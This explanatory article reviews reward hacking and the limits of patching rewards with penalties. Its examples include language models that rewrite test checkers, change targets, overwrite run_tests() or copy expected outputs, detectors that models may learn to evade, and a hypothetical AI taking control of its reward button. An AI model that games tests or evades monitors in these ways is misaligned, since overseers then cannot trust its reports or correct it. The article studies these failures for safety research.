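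Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can create a bias toward short ones. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published method for removing length bias to five reward models. Across all answers in a collection, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. In training, however, reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newer models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias.

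To tell the outcomes apart, a designer can train a model on the repaired reward, or use that reward to pick the best of many answers, and then measure true quality and other biases. This test detects a substitution only if the designer measures the bias that changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough of it to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two cases that emerged only when Lamparth's group ran its own tests. Another twelve reported better answers after training but did not track a full set of other biases. The remaining thirteen did not measure true quality after training. The survey therefore doesn't show how often length penalties cause new faults, because most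 researchers have not run tests that would find them.

### Cheating at an arithmetic game

Automatic checks make new exploits easier to count if researchers can compare the check with the intended task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment for this purpose from an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The language model receives one file with the numbers and the target, and another with a program that checks the solution. It returns edited versions of both files and earns a reward if the check passes.

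In one problem, the model must make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model failed to find a solution and rewrote the checking program so that it approved everything. Another changed the target to 175, which it had managed to reach. The researchers keep the original problem, so they can determine exactly whether a model solved it.

They tested penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. It had first learned to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, of which 1.2 percent cheated. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, it cheated on 96 percent of problems. Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with this reward:

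- 1 for solving the original problem
- 1 − p for passing the check by cheating
- 0 for failing the check

The penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a successful cheat earns 0.25, while an honest failure earns nothing. If the model can honestly solve a share q of the problems, honest attempts earn q on average and constant cheating earns 1 − p. Honesty therefore earns more when q is above 1 − p, which is 0.75 for the smallest penalty and 0.25 for the largest. A model that solved every problem it could and cheated on the rest would earn more than either, so the best policy under the patched reward still cheats whenever the model cannot find a solution.

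In the experiment, however, the penalties brought cheating below 20 percent, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. The share of problems the model solved without cheating kept rising during training. But a model with a cheating rate just below 20 percent could still be solving most problems and cheating on many of those it can't solve.

The other interventions also brought cheating below 20 percent, but some damaged the model's ability to play the game. When the researchers added a strict instruction not to tamper with the check, the share of problems solved fell to zero. A milder instruction left it near 40 percent.

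The penalty in this environment applied to every answer that passed the check without solving the original problem, so there was no nearest unblocked strategy to switch to. Most designers have no test that catches every exploit, and one who did could use it as the reward. Khalifa and colleagues reply that a penalty can work with something simpler than a full test. In their game, all cheating involves changing the files in forbidden ways, which a program can detect by comparing the files before and after.

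The trained models also attempted ordinary programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. They could see a few of the tests, and some cheated by copying the expected results into their code. On HumanEval, the share of cheating among answers that passed the visible tests fell from 0.38 without a penalty to 0.15 with the largest one. On LeetCodeDataset, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The penalty for tampering in the arithmetic game thus reduced a different kind of cheating on other tasks, whereas a designer would fear that such a narrow patch might increase it.

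The cheating rate on HumanEval was still higher than the 0.03 Khalifa and colleagues measured before any of this training. They also used another language model to detect cheating on these problems, and told it to look for copied test values and for fixed results designed to pass the visible tests. It could have missed a trick that fitted neither description.

### When the detector makes mistakes

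In most real projects, the detector will miss some cheats and flag some honest answers. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) studied how much these errors matter. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode programming problems. In the prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its code, but not that it could replace this function with its own.

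Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run without an intervention, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. It ended up cheating in 79 percent of its answers on the test problems. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. Its replacement functions varied widely. For example, some printed results without checking them, some tested only the easiest cases, and some contained wrong tests that matched the model's wrong answers.

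Wong and colleagues compared two ways of handling a flagged answer. A penalty subtracts 3 points, the same amount as the reward for correct code. Filtering removes the answer from that training step, so the model learns nothing from it.

With an exact detector, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and filtering reduced it to 0.9 percent. Both resulting models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Filtering was slightly less effective because the model kept replacing the test function in answers that were otherwise correct. The detector did not flag those answers, so training still reinforced a habit closely linked to cheating.

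The researchers then made the exact detector wrong 10 or 30 percent of the time. They also tried two realistic detectors: a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activity, and a judge, which is a second language model that reads the answer. In most runs, the model either almost never cheated or ended with a cheating rate of 40 to 60 percent. Across all the detectors, cheating rose above 20 percent in four runs with filtering but in only one with penalties.

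Accuracy alone did not predict which runs would fail. The probe was only about 80 percent accurate, yet the model did not cheat at all after training with its penalties. The one penalty run that failed used the detector that was 90 percent accurate. Each set-up had only three runs, so some of this is probably luck. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85 to 95 percent of cheats, and its penalties still gave some protection. Its mistakes were mostly false alarms, which made the model worse at programming.

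The reward function explains how the penalty run failed. Code in the right format earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. A caught cheat therefore kept 0.5 points and a missed one earned 3.5. If the detector caught 90 percent of cheats, the average cheat earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5. The learning algorithm compares answers to the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. On hard problems where most honest answers were wrong, it therefore reinforced cheating. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 would have reduced the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but a correct answer flagged by mistake would then earn −0.5 instead of 3.5. As with bobbing in the five-gait example, a penalty large enough to stop the exploit can also discourage the intended behaviour.

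Filtering reduced programming ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did at the same detector accuracy. But filtering could fail if the detector flagged most answers, because few were left to learn from and a handful of undetected cheats could dominate the training step.

### A cheat that went away and came back

A drop in cheating does not always mean that a repair has worked. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small language models a similar chance to rewrite the tests for their own code, and at first did nothing to discourage it. Training went through three phases:

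1. For about 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their new tests still checked the code, and the code failed them.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded.
3. The models then returned to rewriting the tests, and replaced the checks with statements that merely printed something and always passed.

The same pattern appeared in five runs of each model. Nobody had patched anything, although the pattern resembles a patch that worked briefly before a new exploit appeared. The models gave up the first version of the cheat because it earned nothing, and they later adopted a better version. A designer who had added a weak penalty just before step 10 might have credited it with the improvement.

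Wu and Tang traced the return of cheating to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. When they used easier problems, one model kept solving them and never went back to cheating, while the other solved fewer and did go back. They also limited how many correct answers could count in each training step, and the lower they set the limit, the sooner cheating returned. A penalty may therefore work better on tasks that the model can already do reasonably well.

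### When the detector becomes the target

A penalty for knee contact covers only that exploit, but designers of language models can use a detector that covers a whole class of exploits, including some they have not yet seen. Wu and Tang asked a language model whether each answer appeared to exploit the evaluation, without mentioning rewritten tests. Penalties based on its judgements reduced cheating from 99.9 to 31.6 percent in one of their models and from 78.9 to 23.6 percent in the other.

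Their main method uses the internal activity of the model being trained. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether the speaker wanted to take a shortcut, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem. From these pairs, they derived a direction in the model's activity that was associated with shortcuts. During training, they scored each answer by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction, relative to other answers to the same problem.

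The simplest version of their penalty is

penalty = α × max(z, 0)

where z is how many standard deviations the score lies above the group's average and α is the penalty weight. An answer with a below-average score gets no penalty, but no bonus either. Wu and Tang chose this one-sided form because a bonus would have given the model a reason to push its score down. With their weight of 2, a two-sided formula would have paid 2 points for a score one standard deviation below average, compared with 3 points for passing all the tests.

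The one-sided form removes that bonus but not the whole incentive. A cheating answer with a score two standard deviations above average loses 4 points, and one with an average score loses nothing. A model could still gain by learning to cheat without the internal activity that the detector measures.

A second version, which multiplies the reward by a factor instead of subtracting from it, worked better, reducing cheating to 24.9 percent in one model and 15.1 percent in the other. Both models also solved more programming problems when they could not touch the tests, so they had not simply switched to another way of cheating that fails under that restriction. But Wu and Tang measured cheating by counting rewritten tests, and they do not report searching for other exploits. They did check that the shortcut direction stayed almost the same during ordinary training and during training with the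 loophole, but neither check involved a model that had trained against the detector.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *IR³* that length penalties address wordiness but miss other kinds of reward hacking. Their method reconstructs the reward that a trained model seems to optimise, breaks it into features, and can penalise those that are unusually active in known examples of reward hacking. A penalty on one feature may apply to many different answers. But the method needs examples of the exploit, so designers still have to notice each kind before they can penalise it.

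Once a detector's output affects the reward, the detector is part of the proxy, and training can exploit its mistakes just as it exploits gaps in a unit test. For example, Yang and colleagues report in their survey that strongly penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

Wong and colleagues looked for signs that their model had learned to evade the detectors. In the runs where cheating took over, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training. In the other runs, it changed little or improved. In one failed run that used the probe, the model's later answers contained more comments, including some that misdescribed what the code did. There were too few failed runs to show that the model had learned evasion, and the researchers present it only as a possibility.

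The clearest example again involves length. The judge was less accurate on long answers, and in one run with filtering, the average answer grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in the other runs. The judge began to flag nearly everything, and almost all the answers it passed were cheats. The designers could have set a stricter length limit for the next run, but that would have been another patch, added to protect the judge.

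## What can designers do in place of adding another penalty?

A designer who adds a penalty has to choose its weight and hope that it covers whatever behaviour would otherwise replace the exploit. Designers can set limits on unwanted behaviour instead of choosing weights. Most other alternatives address the behaviours a penalty misses by using information that penalties don't contain, such as recordings of animals, people's judgements or a policy that already behaves acceptably.

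### Limits instead of weights

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit for each unwanted quantity. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return that stays within the limits:

maximise J(π) subject to C_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

Here J(π) is the return of policy π, C_k(π) is how much of the k-th unwanted quantity the policy produces, and d_k is the limit on that quantity. A limit usually has a physical meaning, unlike a penalty weight. For example, Kim and colleagues limit joint speeds and torques to what the motors allow, and can read these values from the file that describes the robot.

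One way to solve the problem is to write it as a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λ_k (C_k(π) − d_k)

With fixed values of λ, this ranks policies exactly as a patched reward with penalty weights λ_k would. But training also adjusts the weights after each update of the policy:

new λ_k = max(0, λ_k + η(C_k(π) − d_k))

A weight rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls when the robot is within it. The step size η controls how fast.

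After its first two patches, the invented five-gait robot hops. It bobs by 1.0 when hopping and by 0.3 when walking. Suppose the limit on bobbing is 0.5, η is 0.5, and the robot relearns fully after each change. The weight starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 per update. After four updates it is 1.0, above the 0.86 at which walking overtakes hopping, so the robot walks. Bobbing is now below the limit, so the weight falls by 0.1 per update. After two more updates it is 0.8, and the robot hops again.

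The designer never had to choose a weight, but the training doesn't settle. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, acknowledge that such methods can oscillate. They recommend damping the updates, which adds more settings. They still prefer limits for any non-negotiable requirement, because a poor step size makes training less effective without changing the problem it is meant to solve, whereas a poor penalty weight defines the wrong problem.

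Their evidence comes from deep learning in general, not from reinforcement learning. In one test, a neural network had to keep no more than half of its parameters. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can meet the limit in one. In another, a classifier had to reach an average prediction of 70 percent for one class. The constrained method hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes tried. None of the same 20 numbers worked as a fixed penalty weight, although a finer search might have found one that did.

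Sometimes no penalty weight works, but a limit does. Suppose the five-gait robot could walk at a speed of only 0.7, and large penalties ruled out sliding and shuffling. The robot would hop if the weight on bobbing were below 2.6 and stand still if it were above 2.6, so no weight would make it walk. A limit of 0.3 on bobbing would rule out hopping and make walking the fastest gait left. The limit must apply at every moment. If it applied only to the average, the robot could hop 30 percent of the time and stand still for the rest, for an average speed of 0.78, which is faster than walking.

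Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, apply their limits at every step. The name stands for Constraints as Terminations, and the method does without a Lagrangian. When the robot breaks a limit, training scales down all the reward it could earn from then on, as if the episode had some probability of ending there:

δ = p × min(1, violation / typical largest violation)

If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts. The typical largest violation is a running average from recent training, so small violations still matter once the robot has stopped making large ones. The designers set p to 1 for knee contact, body contact and hard footfalls. For the other limits, they raise it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. At p = 0.25, a violation half as large as the typical largest violation reduces the robot's future reward by 12.5 percent, and ten such steps in a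 row reduce it by 74 percent.

They trained the small four-legged robot Solo-12 with more than 60 limits and tested it on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. Each row of the table covers 160 attempts on the real robot.

| Version | Obstacles crossed | Sideways stairs crossed | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style limits apply everywhere | 34.4% | 40.0% | 3.7% |
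| Style limits on flat ground only, reward for following commands | 79.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Style limits on flat ground only, commands as a limit too | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |

The second version often stood still instead of walking up the stairs sideways. Standing still is an old way to avoid penalties on movement, and limits evidently do not prevent it. Turning the commands themselves into a limit largely fixed this, but the robot then exceeded its torque limit more often. The limit in the first row is right for one situation and wrong for another, because a robot can't keep its body level while climbing a platform. Strict limits can also prevent learning altogether. In simulation, the robot learned nothing when p was 1 for every limit.

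Designers who use this method must make sure in advance that the robot's rewards can't be negative. Otherwise the robot would gain by losing future reward, as the agent in Irpan's story did when it left the room. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method for harder obstacles, therefore adds 0.5 points for every step the robot survives and doesn't let the total reward fall below zero.

Constraints can make a design easier to reuse. Kim and colleagues write that tuning a legged robot's reward often takes several months. With constraints, they needed only three reward terms and changed a single coefficient to train six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. However, their constraints also set the timing of the feet, so the engineers specified the trot instead of leaving it to training.

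A limit on one quantity can't prevent an exploit that doesn't involve that quantity. The elbow-skid, for example, stays within limits on bobbing, knee contact and torso inversion, and it is faster than walking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

### Replacing many style terms with one

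One way to cover gaits that nobody has thought of is to reward resemblance to a good one. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, used 4.5 seconds of recorded movement from a German Shepherd. They converted the recording to the body of the A1, a four-legged robot, and trained a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the dog's movements from the robot's. It looks at two successive states and aims to output D = 1 for the dog and D = −1 for the robot. The robot's style reward is

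max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

The imitation reward is 1 when the discriminator classifies the robot's movement as the dog's, 0.75 when its output is midway between the two, and 0 when it confidently classifies the movement as the robot's. The full reward weights this at 0.65 and the reward for following speed commands at 0.35. The discriminator keeps training alongside the robot, so an exploit that works early on may stop working later.

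The recording replaced 13 hand-written style terms in a reward function by Rudin and colleagues. Escontrela and colleagues compared these two approaches and a reward with no style terms in simulation. They measured the energy each robot used relative to its weight and the distance it covered.

| Reward | Energy measure at 0.8 m/s | Energy measure at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed commands only | 8.00 | 5.18 |
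| With 13 style terms | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| With dog recording | 0.93 | 1.12 |

Without a style reward, the robot followed its speed commands accurately by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which exploited errors in the simulator. With the recording, its movements also worked on the real A1, and it changed gait as it sped up.

Kim and colleagues object that this approach limits a controller to the motions in the data. The limit is not strict, since the A1 followed speeds and turns that were missing from the recording, but a few seconds of a dog on flat ground provide little guidance for climbing. The designer also needs a recording of a suitable body. The method remains in use for movements that are hard to describe with reward terms, such as the vaulting that Chen and colleagues taught their humanoid in 2026. The designer must still choose how to weight style against task, and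 the discriminator is a learned proxy whose mistakes a policy could exploit.

Energy use can also stand in for a list of style terms, and it needs no recording. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, gave the A1 this reward:

r = 20·v_target − 20|v_x − v_target| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04·τ·q̇

The first term is a bonus for staying upright, v_y is sideways speed and ω is the turning rate. The last term calculates mechanical power by summing each motor's torque times its speed. A robot that stands still gets zero reward because the bonus and the speed error cancel. A robot that moves at the target speed gets the bonus minus the energy penalty.

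The robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, although no reward term specified a gait. When walking, it used about a third as much energy per metre as a conventional controller (30.7 against 87.0). Torque, foot slip, joint speed and sudden changes of action also fell during training without being penalised.

The energy term has flaws too, such as rewarding the robot when a joint moves against its motor. Another project prevented this a year later by penalising the absolute value of mechanical work. Fu and colleagues also mention adding penalties for hard footfalls on rough ground, where the impacts could damage the robot. When they trained on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits, which they fixed by making the ground slightly uneven, without changing the reward.

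### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot doesn't have to take its reward function literally. In inverse reward design, it asks which intended rewards would explain why somebody wrote this one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the central assumption: designers are likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour that they really want in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives

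P(w | w', M) ∝ P(w' | w, M) × P(w)

Here w' is the written reward, M is the training environment and w is a candidate for the intended reward. P(w) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. The other factor is how likely a designer with intention w was to write w'. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it proportional to

exp(β × the return, measured by w, of the behaviour that w' produces in M)

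where β reflects how good designers are at choosing proxies.

In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses a map to a target. The target is worth 1, each square of dirt 0.1 and each square of grass −0.2. The designer forgot about lava, which does not occur in training but covers 5 percent of the test map. A robot that takes the reward literally has no reason to avoid the lava.

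Since the training map has no lava, the value of lava doesn't affect any behaviour there. The robot therefore can't infer that value from the written reward, and every candidate remains as plausible as before. Suppose the candidates are −10, 0 and 1, and crossing one lava square would save the robot 0.5 points. If it plans for the worst candidate, it expects to lose 9.5 points by crossing, so it goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot also avoided the lava, even though it had no built-in way to recognise lava and had to work from raw observations.

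By the same calculation, the robot would avoid everything new, including a harmless puddle or a square the designer would have wanted it to visit. It would be of little use in a changing environment unless somebody told it which new things are safe.

He and Dragan apply the same idea to the patching cycle by treating each revision of the reward as further evidence about the intended one. During development, their method looks for environments where the current reward is likely to go wrong and shows them to the designer. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments faster than the usual process did. However, the search covers only situations that the simulator can produce, and the designer still has to recognise that the car is doing something wrong.

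### Learning the rule behind several patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong proposes that an AI should treat patches as examples of a general rule and work out the rule, as people do. Someone who hears "don't break white vases" and then "don't break blue vases" soon guesses that they shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hopes that an AI that had learned not to vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey drunk people might eventually infer that it shouldn't imprison small children.

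The patches alone don't determine which rule is right. Bans on breaking white, blue and red vases fit the rule "break no vases", but they also fit "break no vases in a colour that somebody has mentioned". To learn the first rule, the AI has to prefer simpler rules. One commenter on the post is optimistic that it will, because neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions that generalise to new examples, and an exception for mauve vases would make the rule more complicated.

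Another commenter replies that the simplest rule may be the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from the button, and an AI that believes this may try to take control of the button. Armstrong similarly worries in the post that the AI might just learn to manipulate people.

Someone else finds the vase example unrealistic. They argue that a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things, and that people who patch real systems know them well enough to write fairly general patches. In a later exchange, a commenter who appears to be Armstrong says he no longer really agrees with the post.

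Armstrong did not test his proposal. The closest evidence here comes from Khalifa and colleagues, whose penalty for tampering in an arithmetic game also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems. So a patch can generalise beyond the behaviour it penalises, at least to a related kind of cheating. But nobody chose how far it would generalise, and a robot that learned too broad a rule from its patches might avoid even dusting the vases.

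### Asking people to compare behaviours

For some tasks, people recognise success easily but can't write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the answers:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

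R_A is the sum of the rewards the network assigns to the steps in clip A. If clip A's total is one point higher than clip B's, the network predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. The agent trains on these learned rewards while people compare new clips of its behaviour, so the reward function keeps changing as the behaviour changes.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from a person's comparisons of clips, without anyone having to define a backflip. It needed about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. If the robot had started to do something odd, the person could have preferred other clips without working out which term to add to the reward function.

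The same project produced a well-known exploit. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object with its hand, and people judged it from a video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth. This repair addressed one trick after somebody had noticed it, although it changed what the judges saw and not the reward formula.

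Designers who use comparisons therefore have to consider what people can't see instead of what the reward function omits. Dharna and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that minimises visible clutter by hiding things under tables or in the wrong cabinets. Someone comparing photographs of the room might well prefer this robot to a slower one that put everything away. Judges can also prefer things that have little to do with the task. The chatbot reward models that favour long answers were trained on comparisons like these.

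People remain useful as judges. In Ma and colleagues' Gran Turismo experiment, agents drove acceptably far more often when a person commented on the races than when a language model did. But the experiment needed only one person to comment on a few races, and a task that is longer or harder to observe would need more supervision.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers usually choose a proxy because it fits the task for ordinary behaviour. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. The proxy fails when training finds behaviour that rarely occurs in ordinary traffic, such as cars waiting on the slip road forever. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the intended reward in the situations that arise under a base policy, such as a model of human driving. They define reward hacking as training on the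 proxy that produces a policy worse at the intended task than the base policy.

This standard is easier to meet than unhackability, which allows no reversal anywhere in the ranking of policies. It also leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. Then

gain on the task ≥ (1/r) × [gain on the proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

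The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

χ² = Σ (new visits)² / (base visits) − 1

The sum covers all state-action pairs, and visits are measured as shares of the discounted total. Suppose a car spends 1 percent of its time waiting on the slip road under the base policy and 50 percent under the new one. Ignoring all other differences, χ² is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1, or about 24. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy return must rise by almost three standard deviations before the formula guarantees that task performance has not fallen. If waiting rose only from 1 to 2 percent, a gain of 0.06 standard deviations would be enough.

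To use this in training, designers subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return. This is still a weighted penalty, but it applies to any behaviour that is rare under the base policy, including exploits nobody has seen.

Developers of language models already do something similar. They usually penalise differences between the probabilities that the new and old models give to each action. Their measure, KL divergence, grows more slowly than χ² when a behaviour becomes much more common. Whether designers compare actions or visits makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but small changes in an agent's actions can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

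The table shows returns on the intended task in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues used. Higher (less negative) numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. For glucose, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the intended task and the proxy from Pan and colleagues' version, so the task is health and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
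|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented the collapse in all three and improved on the base policy. In traffic and glucose, it did nearly as well as training on the intended reward. However, these results are for the best of several penalty weights, and a designer without the intended reward can't be sure of picking that weight. The designer could calculate a suggested weight from the formula, but would first have to estimate r.

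The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to. In the pandemic simulation, the result was much nearer to the base policy than to the best policy available. A robot that has only ever fallen over has no such policy. If the base policy never takes a good action, the guarantee doesn't cover any policy that does. Laidlaw and colleagues promise only a way to avoid doing worse than the base policy, not an improvement on it. A trained discriminator estimates the visit measure, and that estimate can be wrong.

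### What to do after finding an exploit

Several of these methods need preparation that a designer may not have done before discovering an exploit. The following steps need only a simulator, the current reward function and a way to demonstrate the intended behaviour.

1. Find out whether the reward or the environment is at fault. Change the environment, keep the reward and retrain. Fu and colleagues' energy reward failed in all ten runs on flat ground and worked on uneven ground, so new penalties would have addressed the wrong problem. If the agent has found a bug in the simulator, the designer can often fix the bug, as the StarCraft researchers did when the game's built-in AI took over their units.

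2. Compute the return of the intended behaviour and of the exploit. A script, a person with a controller or a rough calculation may be enough for the intended behaviour. If the exploit earns more, the reward has to change, and the difference shows by how much. If the intended behaviour earns more, the search has got stuck, and potential-based shaping or a better starting policy may help. Popov and colleagues' robot arm could earn more by stacking its brick than by holding it, so it needed guidance, not a penalty for holding. In Hungry Thirsty, the same calculation shows that the obvious patch to participant 25's reward would have failed.

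3. Decide whether the new term expresses a requirement or a preference. Ramirez and colleagues recommend a limit for a requirement with a known threshold and a penalty for something to trade off against other goals. Then rescore the intended behaviour and all the old exploits under the new reward before training again. In the five-gait example, this would have shown that a bobbing weight of 4 brings back the back-slide.

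4. Test the retrained policy on a measure that the reward doesn't include. Answer length and a multiple-choice score made Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty look successful, but a test with open questions revealed a loss of accuracy. For Gran Turismo Sophy, stewards and test drivers provided the independent check. The measure stops being independent once the designer starts adjusting the reward to improve it.

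5. Repeat the tests after any change of algorithm, model size or training time. Larger networks turned acceptable policies into bad ones for several of Pan and colleagues' proxies. Booth and colleagues found almost no agreement between most algorithms about which rewards were best. Ramirez and colleagues add that penalty weights rarely transfer to a new task or network. Recordings of old exploits make part of this check cheap, because a designer can rescore them under a revised reward without training anything.
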